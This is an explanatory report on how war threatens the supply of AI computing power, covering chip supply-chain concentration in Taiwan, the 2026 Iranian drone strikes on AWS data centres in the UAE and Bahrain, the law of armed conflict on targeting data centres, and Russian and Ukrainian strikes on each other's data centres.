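# War and physical attacks as disruptions to the supply of AI computing power

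## What AI computing depends on and how war can interrupt it

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors. Their combined processing power, known as compute, limits how quickly companies can train new models and how many people can use existing ones. A few factories make these processors, and large data centres at fixed sites house them. The factories and data centres depend on electricity, fuel and materials, some of which arrive by ship through narrow sea lanes. War can interrupt the supply of compute at several points, as it did in 2026, when Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf in March and Ukrainian drones hit others in Russia in October. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, would do far more damage, and a nuclear war would do even more.

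### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design, usually from a company that owns no chip factory. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI processors, and its rival AMD both work this way. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. All four companies are American. An attack is unlikely to destroy a design, since copies of the files can be kept in many places. But engineers design each processor for one manufacturer's production process, and moving it to another requires redesign and months of testing. Dependence on Taiwan therefore begins at the design stage. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported in September 2026 that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan (*The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*).

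The design then goes to a chip plant, or "fab", where machines build up circuits on silicon wafers over several months. A company that runs fabs to make other firms' designs is called a foundry. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose customers include Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 62%, based on 2024 capacity data, and TSMC's share of world foundry revenue at 70%. Newer estimates of TSMC's revenue share are slightly higher. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 73% of what it calls the pure-foundry market.

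None of these figures directly measures Taiwan's share of AI processor production. TSMC's revenue includes output from its plants abroad. The 62% covers phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips, and the remaining 38% includes production lines that the biggest AI chip designers hardly use, so Taiwan's share of AI processors is probably higher. There is also little spare capacity. TrendForce found TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines (smaller numbers mean newer processes) fully booked, mainly because of AI servers, so a customer that lost its place on one line could regain it only by displacing another customer.

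TSMC is building its most important capacity outside Taiwan in Phoenix, Arizona, under a plan that it puts at $265 billion. As of December 2026, one plant there is in production. It has made chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a 4-nanometre-class process recent enough for serious AI hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a process of the same class. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* describes the plant's yields, the share of chips that work, as comparable to those in Taiwan. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives targets of the second half of 2027 for 3-nanometre chips at the second plant and the end of the decade for 2-nanometre chips at the third. TSMC broke ground on the fifth plant on 4 December (AMD, 2026) and has given no production date for it.

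TSMC's second Arizona plant shows how slow it is to bring a chip plant into production in peacetime. Builders finished the structure in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the installation of equipment was due to begin only in the fourth quarter of 2026. After that, engineers must get the line to produce usable chips, and customers must qualify their designs on it. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once every announced plant is complete. Most of the rest would still be in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that American plants will matter before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage, citing shortages of labour and water.

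A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron of the United States, so the supply chain has a second point of concentration in South Korea, not far from the first. Bloomberg Economics models a war between the United States and China that disrupts Korean ports. Memory also depends partly on the foundries, because each stack sits on a layer of logic circuits called a base die. TrendForce lists base dies among Samsung's new foundry orders, and it describes memory shortages as widespread even without a war.

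Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working part. TSMC's method, CoWoS (short for chip on wafer on substrate), is the standard one for large AI chips, and demand has exceeded TSMC's capacity for years. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts that capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028. As of June 2026, many of the chips TSMC made in Phoenix, Arizona, still went back to Asia for packaging, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026). A blockade of Taiwan, meaning the use or threat of force to stop ships and aircraft reaching or leaving the island, could therefore delay even chips that TSMC had made in the United States.

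AI processors can be packaged outside Taiwan, but as of late 2026 not on the scale the AI industry would need. Intel already runs an advanced packaging site in Rio Rancho, New Mexico. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, considers the newest version of Intel's method, EMIB-T, the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI processors and expects Google to use it in a coming chip, the TPU v9. EMIB-T would help designers who plan for it from the start much more than those whose processors are already laid out for CoWoS. TSMC's packaging plant in Arizona is in early construction, and TrendForce reports a target of 2029 for it and a 2028 start for a nearby campus belonging to Amkor, an American packaging company. Nvidia has made Amkor a prepayment to speed up the expansion of American capacity, according to *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao,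 2026). In September 2026 Amkor nearly tripled the planned cleanroom space, to about 93,000 square metres, and raised the investment to roughly $12 billion.

Server makers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into racks with networking and cooling. AMD's Helios system relies on the Taiwanese companies Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec for its hardware, and on two Taiwanese packaging and testing firms, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware. But assembly is easier to move than chipmaking, and Taiwan's server makers already do some assembly in Mexico and elsewhere.

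The last step is the data centre, a building or campus that supplies the servers with power, cooling and network links. Ownership is less concentrated than in chipmaking. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run sites in many countries, with the largest concentration in the United States. Training the most advanced models is more demanding than ordinary cloud work, and only a few sites can do it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* explains that this training requires massive clusters of specialised chips, huge supplies of electricity and sophisticated cooling. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), reports that delivery times for transformers, which convert grid electricity to the voltages a site can use, have risen from under a year to more than four years.

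### Losing stock and losing flow

AI compute has what economists call a stock, the chips already installed, and a flow, the new chips delivered each year. A missile that destroys a data centre reduces the stock, while a shutdown at a chip plant reduces the flow.

In a hypothetical world with 100 units of compute, 5 more arrive each month. An attack that destroys 2 units removes 2% of that compute immediately, and new deliveries replace it in less than two weeks. If deliveries stop completely, the world loses no compute that day, but after a year it has 100 units instead of 160, and the gap widens every month until production resumes. In practice, the gap would open after a delay, because wafers the plant has already finished can still be packaged and some buyers hold spare chips. Bloomberg Economics includes stockpiles among the factors that could soften the shock.

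Losing existing chips does more harm when the supply of new ones is also cut, because the destroyed chips are then harder to replace. The attacks of 2026 hit owners with very different access to new chips. AWS has committed to replacing its damaged equipment in the Gulf, and it can buy more. Yandex, the Russian internet company whose data centres Ukraine hit, ran its three supercomputers on Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia cannot easily obtain again. In a Taiwan war, everyone would be closer to Yandex's position, because destroyed servers would be hard to replace while the chip plants stood idle. A damaged site may also need new power transformers, which can take four years to get.

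A cloud outage, one of three harms that news reports tend to run together, interrupts services that people are using now. After the Yandex strikes, Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and navigating the streets. The remedy is to run the same service somewhere else. *When war reaches cloud, AI becomes target*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, notes that the biggest cloud companies can shift work between regions relatively quickly, but that this advantage disappears where governments have tied classified military and intelligence systems deeply into commercial cloud services. Moving the service also fails for any customer that kept the only copy of its data in the building that burned.

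A lost training run harms the developer more than the public. Training a large model occupies a large cluster for weeks or months, so engineers save copies of the model at intervals. If a recent copy survives at another site, they lose only the work done since it was saved. They must still find another cluster of similar size, which may take longer than repeating the lost work when computing power is scarce. If chip deliveries halt, existing models stay in service and existing clusters keep training, but expansion stops for every buyer at once, and no other region has spare chips to supply. Of the three disruptions, this is the most serious for the pace of AI development, and it would also be the hardest to notice in the first few weeks.

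### Why data centres are exposed

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, from October 2026, says data centres are exposed because of their size, fixed locations and integrated systems. It puts their historical average size at about 100,000 square feet (some 9,300 square metres), with AI sites far larger. Iran has openly threatened the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, which developers first planned at ten square miles. Defending every part of such an area is difficult. Size also offers some protection, since one drone cannot destroy a campus that large, and an operator may lose one hall but keep the rest.

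Data centres cannot be moved out of danger, which is the usual military response to a threat. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States pulled out of Britain that same month. Most data centres are also above ground, where they are hard to hide. The Lowy Institute points out that they must be built near good supplies of energy and water, which often puts them near cities and makes even undisclosed sites easy to find.

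Integration means that the servers work only while the systems around them work. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, stresses that data centres depend on local power, water and data links, any of which an attacker can hit instead of the building. Damage also spreads inside the building. In the Gulf, the strikes disrupted the power supply and set off the fire-suppression systems, and the water damaged the equipment further. Integration seems the most important feature for judging losses, because the damage to computing can be much larger than the damage to the structure. It is also the feature that engineers can do something about, with separate power feeds and distant copies of data. Cloud companies already divide a region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres that run separately so that one can fail alone. This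 arrangement suits fires and power cuts, but an enemy who can reach one zone can often reach its neighbours.

### Three families of scenario

The scenarios in the literature fall into three groups. In one, strikes on data centres destroy installed chips, and the effects stay mostly local as long as new chips keep arriving. In another, the loss of chipmaking stops the supply of new chips to the whole world at once.

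Chipmaking could stop without a direct hit on a plant. Bloomberg Economics describes several ways a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cause this: stray damage from strikes on nearby military targets, cyberattacks, severed undersea cables, loss of utilities, and engineers unwilling to work under siege. A blockade would stop exports and cut off supplies but leave the buildings intact. An undamaged plant that kept its staff could restart much sooner than anyone could build a new one.

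Nuclear escalation is the third family, and here the distinction between stock and flow starts to become less clear. A nuclear explosion at high altitude sends out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Explosions on the ground would kill the people who run the plants, and a large nuclear exchange could disrupt the climate and the food supply. Most economic studies leave out these effects. Bloomberg Economics assumes that no one uses nuclear weapons and that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland, though it acknowledges that a real war would carry significant risks of both.

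### What counts as a tail risk

Analysts call some of these scenarios tail risks, after the thin ends of a probability curve. A tail risk is an outcome they judge unlikely within a stated period but very damaging if it happens. A claim about a tail risk is hard to assess if it omits the probability, the period or the damage.

The time period is the part of a risk estimate that people most often leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a war over Taiwan is 2% in any one year and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one war in ten years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An investor who plans to sell next spring can fairly call the war a tail risk, but the owner of a chip plant with decades of use ahead of it probably cannot. The size of the loss matters just as much. Bloomberg Economics calls the probability of war low for now and estimates the first-year cost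 at about $10.6 trillion. At the illustrative 2% a year, the expected annual loss would be about $212 billion, which few people would ignore even though war next year is unlikely.

An event can also stop being a tail risk once it has happened. At the start of 2026, an operator in the Gulf could have treated a drone strike on a commercial data centre as a remote possibility. By mid-October, Iran had hit AWS sites in two countries, Russia and Ukraine had struck each other's data centres, and Iran's security chief had warned that data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed. Such a strike is now an ordinary hazard for a site within range of a country at war. A strike on a large AI training campus in the United States and the destruction of TSMC's plants are still tail risks, and the Gulf attacks are weak evidence about the probability of either.

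### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method covers all three families. Observed attacks are the firmest evidence because they show what weapons did to real buildings and how long the owners took to recover, but they are few, and the sites they struck were much smaller than the largest AI campuses. Earthquakes, fires and power cuts at chip plants also give recovery times, but in those cases the roads were open and suppliers could send help. War games, in which experts play the two sides of a conflict, can reveal decisions and sequences of events that nobody had thought of. They can't be used to estimate how likely a war is, because the organisers decide in advance that it happens.

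Economic models estimate how much output would be lost if chips were lost, and their results depend heavily on the assumed link between the two. Bloomberg Economics assumes that production in industries that use chips falls in line with chip supply. If production in all of those industries stopped, its estimate of the damage from a war would rise from 9.6% of world output to more than 15%. Physical models of nuclear effects are based on known physics and old tests, but nobody has exposed a modern data centre to a real electromagnetic pulse. Calculations of how much an attack would delay AI are transparent, but their accuracy depends on guesses about growth.

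Market prices are useful for estimating the chance of war because traders lose money when they are wrong. But prices provide little information about events after which nobody could collect, and many insurance policies have a war exclusion, a clause that excludes damage from war, so their premiums don't reflect that risk. For a war without precedent, expert judgement is often the only source of a probability, and there have been too few such wars to tell which experts estimate it well.

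## Observed attacks: Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and their opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones against the Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody had used physical weapons against a public cloud company's infrastructure before.

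### How three data centres failed

AWS's UAE region has three availability zones. Zone 2 failed first, at about four in the afternoon local time on 1 March. AWS initially said only that "objects" had struck the building, "creating sparks and fire", and that the fire department had shut off the power and the generators (CRN, *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*). Zone 3 lost power the next morning, which AWS at first called a localised power issue. Early on 3 March, Gulf time, the company confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two UAE facilities and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). RUSI puts both direct hits before sunrise on 1 March, which is hard to reconcile with the times AWS posted as the zones went down.

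The drones damaged the structures, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Firefighters also need the electricity off, so zone 2 lost both its main supply and its backup generators, which data centres keep in case the public grid fails. AWS then had to repair cooling and power systems, coordinate with the authorities and make sure the buildings were safe for staff.

IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, shows how the failure then spread through the software. Many AWS services rely on two others: S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database. Faults in those two disrupted Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, and RDS, which hosts conventional databases. Customers could not start new virtual servers anywhere in the region, even in zone 1, which no drone had hit, although AWS expected servers already running there to continue. The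 web console that customers use to manage their accounts also failed while AWS was urging them to move their work elsewhere. By 3 March customers could store and retrieve new files again, but full access to older ones required repairs to the buildings.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time lengthened within a day. On the morning of 2 March it estimated "multiple hours", by that evening "at least a day", and by the early hours of 3 March it would say only that recovery would be prolonged. In September it gave up on recovering some of the data. AWS made the early estimates before its engineers could inspect the damage properly, and an operator in any other war zone would probably have the same problem.

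### Later damage in Bahrain

Damage after 1 March turned a partial outage in AWS's Bahrain region into a total one. One facility there was damaged at the start of the war. On 24 March, AWS confirmed that the region had been disrupted after further drone attacks but did not specify the location or the damage, according to AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Amazon asked customers still in the affected regions to keep moving out. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that a second availability zone went down in April, which took the whole region offline.

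Iran may have attacked again in the summer. On 21 July its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, announced that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. The IRGC called the attack retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim, and neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed it. AWS's status page would have looked the same whether or not the missiles landed, because the region had already been down for months. AWS later found damage across several Bahrain zones, but this may have been earlier damage, since two zones were already out of service by April.

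### Why separate zones protected some customers and failed others

S3 spreads files over a region's zones so that it can keep working if it loses any one of them completely. When zone 2 failed on 1 March, S3 kept working normally, and customers who ran their applications across several zones were also unaffected. Once zone 3 had also failed, S3 had lost more zones than it was designed to withstand, and customers had trouble both storing and retrieving files.

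The protection depends on zones failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of being out of service at a given moment, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least two are out together is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Now suppose instead that an enemy has a 1% chance of attacking the region, and that half of such attacks knock out two zones. The chance of losing two is then 0.5%, nearly 17 times higher, even though the buildings and software are the same.

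On 15 September AWS announced that it had lost the data customers held only in zone 2 of the UAE region or only in Bahrain. Customers who had followed the usual advice and spread their data across several Bahrain zones lost it too, because the damage exceeded what multi-zone services can withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In the UAE, AWS was still working on zones 1 and 3 and on equipment that all three zones share, so data with a copy there may still be recoverable. Customers with a copy in another region could restore it and resume operations. AWS says most customers re-established their operations elsewhere, but the number who did not is unknown.

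Keeping a copy of the data abroad is the obvious remedy, but laws on where data may be stored can rule it out. AWS told customers to take such laws into account when choosing a new region. RUSI sees the strikes as a challenge to the argument that a country's data is safest at home. It also says that if Iran treats American cloud companies as targets, a government that moves its services to another of their data centres still faces some of the risk.

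Repairs have been slow. In September AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and promised more news "in the coming months", according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. It postponed its next update on Bahrain to early 2027, when that region will have been offline for about nine months, and gave no reopening date for either region. Amazon is large enough to afford the repairs, but few owners would install expensive new servers while the attacker is still threatening to return. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how fast engineers could rebuild in peacetime.

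### What the strikes did to AI work

Most of the known harm fell on users outside AI. RUSI describes disruption to payments, banking, business software and consumer services. SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models, was one of nearly a hundred services affected in the UAE. Stargate UAE, the Gulf's largest planned AI cluster, was still under construction, so the drones could not interrupt large-scale training there.

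After a strike, an AI service can use a copy of its model stored in another country, because the model's files change only when its developer releases a new version. A bank needs an up-to-date copy, since its records change with every transaction. The harder problem for the AI service is finding chips to run the model on. Justin Copie, who heads the AWS partner company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that few people realise how scarce computing capacity is, including capacity for running AI models. Customers leaving the Gulf had to compete with everyone else for that capacity.

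The loss was small on a world scale. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. AWS's revenue reached a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the strikes. Worldwide revenue does not measure the harm to Gulf customers, but it suggests that the damage to three data centres made little difference to the supply of computing elsewhere. For AI, the strikes' effect on what companies build in the Gulf in future may matter more.

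### What Iran claimed and what analysts infer

Amazon confirmed the drone strikes and the damage. The IRGC claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. It also told Iranian state media that the attacks were meant to identify the data centres' role in enemy military and intelligence work. Neither IRGC statement is evidence that any military work was running in the three buildings.

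Iran probably targeted the UAE data centres deliberately, though this is an inference. RUSI considers it highly likely, because Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets with some precision and its drones can easily find a building that large. RUSI also points to a list of "legitimate targets" that the Iranian news agency Tasnim published after the strikes, which included AWS. The list is weaker evidence, because a government can claim afterwards that it intended an accidental hit.

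RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these sites. AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, a US military program built by the software company Palantir, and shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but a cloud company can run such work in any of dozens of places. RUSI finds other motives more convincing: damaging the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, using up its air defences, disrupting daily life, and adding to the economic pressure on Washington that Iran was exerting mainly by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames the United States, arguing that it first made investment in these sites a test of loyalty for Gulf governments and then gave the sites a military role.

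### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this definition as customary law, which binds all states.

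A data centre that holds both hospital records and targeting software can meet both conditions. A group of international lawyers led by Michael Schmitt concluded in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) that digital infrastructure used by both civilians and armed forces is a military objective. Article 51 still forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. RUSI describes a stricter rule than the treaty's, in which the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm.

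Lawyers disagree about whether deleting civilian data counts as damage to a civilian object. Most of Schmitt's group held that it does not in itself, because data is not an "object" in the legal sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that digital files deserve the same protection as the paper ones they replaced. The buildings and servers in the Gulf were objects on either view, but the answer affects how much weight the permanently lost records carry in judging proportionality.

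In the RUSI commentary, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, who research cyber security and military technology, doubt that the strikes were justified even if American or Israeli forces did use the buildings. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where each one's work runs, so an attacker cannot reliably tell a civilian site from a military one. Work can also move to another region, which further weakens the legal case for the strikes, because destroying a building brings little military advantage if the software is soon running again in Europe.

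The IRGC's stated purpose, to learn what a building does by bombing it, makes its legal position worse, because Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military before they attack. Tehran also said it was responding to American attacks on civilian sites in Iran. That justification fails under the protocol too, since Article 52 bans reprisals against civilian objects, though whether the ban also binds states outside the treaty is disputed.

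It is harder to judge whether an unfinished data centre is a military objective. "Purpose" in Article 52 covers intended future use, so a site that armed forces plan to use could qualify before it opens. An attacker would need evidence of such a plan, and American ownership is not sufficient evidence.

### Threats against companies and the redesign of the UAE campus

Iran soon extended its threats beyond Amazon. On 11 March Tasnim published a list of "Iran's new targets" that covered Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud sites in Israel and the Gulf. By 17 March Nvidia, IBM and Palantir were also on Iran's list, according to Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026). Telegram channels linked to the IRGC then named 18 companies, as Anadolu Agency's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026) reported. Seventeen were American, and the other was G42, the Emirati AI company leading the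 Stargate UAE project. The IRGC warned employees of the American companies to leave their workplaces.

In early April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. They released a video with a purported map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) took the threat seriously because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centres. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

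Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said in September that the UAE was revising the plan. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. The first phase would go ahead on its existing site with some added protection from air attack. For the rest, officials were considering underground construction, interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. The most sensitive data, including military data, might be stored inside mountains. Keeping military work in separate buildings could strengthen the legal protection of the other buildings,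 provided an attacker knew about the separation and respected it.

Spreading the capacity out would limit the loss from any one attack. If the 5 gigawatts were divided equally among ten sites, losing one site would remove 10% of the capacity. But ten sites would need ten sets of defences, and a developer training one large model across several sites would need very fast links between them. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect cost or timing, or how close officials were to a final plan.

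G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review to meet security standards. OpenAI, one of the American partners, reported "good progress". Both replies are consistent with what the sources said, because the first phase can stay on schedule while planners redesign the rest. The first 200 megawatts, 4% of the full campus, were due to start operating in 2026, and whether they do will be better evidence of progress than any company statement.

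Opinions differ on whether investors will stay. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) described investment across the region as under threat after the IRGC's July claim. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens, but he expected them to respond by protecting their infrastructure better. RUSI notes that the region's original attractions, including cheap energy and government investment funds, remain. The UAE also has a deal to protect, having agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips. On the evidence so far, companies seem more likely to change how they build in the Gulf than to leave, though those speaking publicly for the projects have a financial stake in them.

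### Undersea cables and the state of the war

In October Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran could attack cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region if war with the United States resumed. The Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, reports that Andreas Krieg, who teaches security studies at King's College London, took the warning seriously but thought Iran more capable of serious disruption than of systematically destroying the Gulf's digital infrastructure. Later that month Yadollah Javani, a senior IRGC official, said that Iran could target seven major internet cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz. Two anonymous Iranian security officials said in Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) that such plans existed, and one added that Iran would try to prevent repairs.

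Cutting the Hormuz cables would probably have a limited effect worldwide. Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, told Reuters that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait. Gulf data centres could suffer much more. A cluster training a model could continue with data already on site, but a data centre serving users abroad would lose business even if its servers were undamaged.

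The Red Sea is a far more important route. TeleGeography estimates that cables there carry more than 90% of the data capacity between Europe and Asia. They pass through Bab al-Mandeb, a strait about 26 kilometres wide at its narrowest. In September the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni armed movement, captured territory along that coast, and by October they were fighting government forces around the strait. Even an accidental cut there could take a long time to fix, because repair ships in a war zone need permits and guarantees of safety.

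The fighting between Iran and the United States has stopped and restarted several times. An April ceasefire led to a memorandum of understanding in June, but days of strikes soon strained it. On 28 June an American official said that both sides had agreed to halt attacks and renew talks (The Straits Times, *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks*, 2026), but by late July the United States was bombing Iran nightly. The intense fighting had largely ended by October, although attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz continued. In November the two governments were negotiating quietly (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

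On 30 November Rezaei again spoke about data centres, claiming that attacking them if American strikes resumed could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He meant American companies' sites still under construction in the region, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. The claim looks exaggerated. Destroying unfinished buildings would cost their investors a great deal but remove little working compute, and Stargate UAE's $30 billion budget is less than a seventh of Amazon's planned spending for 2026.

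In early December, the talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks of the war, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States said it was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran still claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz.

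## Observed attacks: strikes on data centres in Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine began sustained strikes on each other's data centres in autumn 2026, more than four years into their war. Russia struck first, in September, mostly hitting internet companies in Kyiv. Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on Yandex and on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The two companies are Russia's leading AI developers, and the buildings Ukraine hit housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers.

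### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

On 23 September Russian drones damaged data centres and other telecommunications sites in Kyiv. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that, according to the government, about 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems. Utels, an internet provider, lost power at the data centre that held its core equipment but restored service to most customers in about two hours. Another provider, Pautina, had damage at several sites and temporarily lost nearly half its network.

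More strikes followed almost daily. Overnight into 24 September Russia damaged equipment at the hosting companies CityHost and MiroHost, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). On 25 September a strike damaged a Datagroup data centre in a Kyiv office building, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Cosmonova's data centre, in another Kyiv office building, had to shut down the next day, which interrupted several television channels. A third Kyiv data centre, dline.ua, was destroyed, as its parent company confirmed on 1 October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026). By 8 October Russia had damaged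 or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies.

Most of these companies were internet providers and web hosts, so the attacks disrupted connectivity rather than AI. Ukraine had also limited the damage by storing critical data on servers in allied European countries, according to the Associated Press report *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), published by Fortune.

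Russia's defence ministry said the data centres handled intelligence data for the Ukrainian armed forces, and named several, including sites belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). Nobody has independently verified the military role. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the sites civilian infrastructure and said people need the internet to receive missile warnings. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argued that Russia had a broader motive and was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Both explanations could be right, since a network that serves a whole city at war probably carries some military traffic.

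The Russian strikes seem to have continued into December. On 7 December the ministry announced that it had hit an Ukrtelecom data centre in Kharkiv that served Ukrainian forces. *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relies solely on the ministry's statement.

### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and others

Ukrainian drones reached the first Yandex site, in Sasovo in the Ryazan region, on the night of 7–8 October. They started a fire that shut down the data centre completely but injured nobody. At the time it was unclear whether Ukraine had targeted the data centre. It occupies former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool maker with links to the defence industry, and the drones came down on the factory's grounds, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers*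 (2026). An accident seems unlikely, because drones hit Yandex's data centre in Kaluga the next night and the one in Vladimir on the night of 10–11 October.

Kaluga is a 63-megawatt campus and the largest data centre in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. In statements collected in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026), Yandex acknowledged that Kaluga lost only part of its infrastructure, whereas the Vladimir data centre went offline entirely.

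On 14 October Ukraine hit a Sberbank data centre in Balakovo, in the Saratov region. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said that all its services were running normally. The simplest explanation is that the site was not yet serving customers, since the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as still under construction. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, quotes a military blogger who instead cited the lack of disruption as an example of how owners can protect their assets. Russian state media reported in 2024 that the site would house the country's biggest supercomputer, due to start in 2027. Sberbank has not said whether the attack will delay it.

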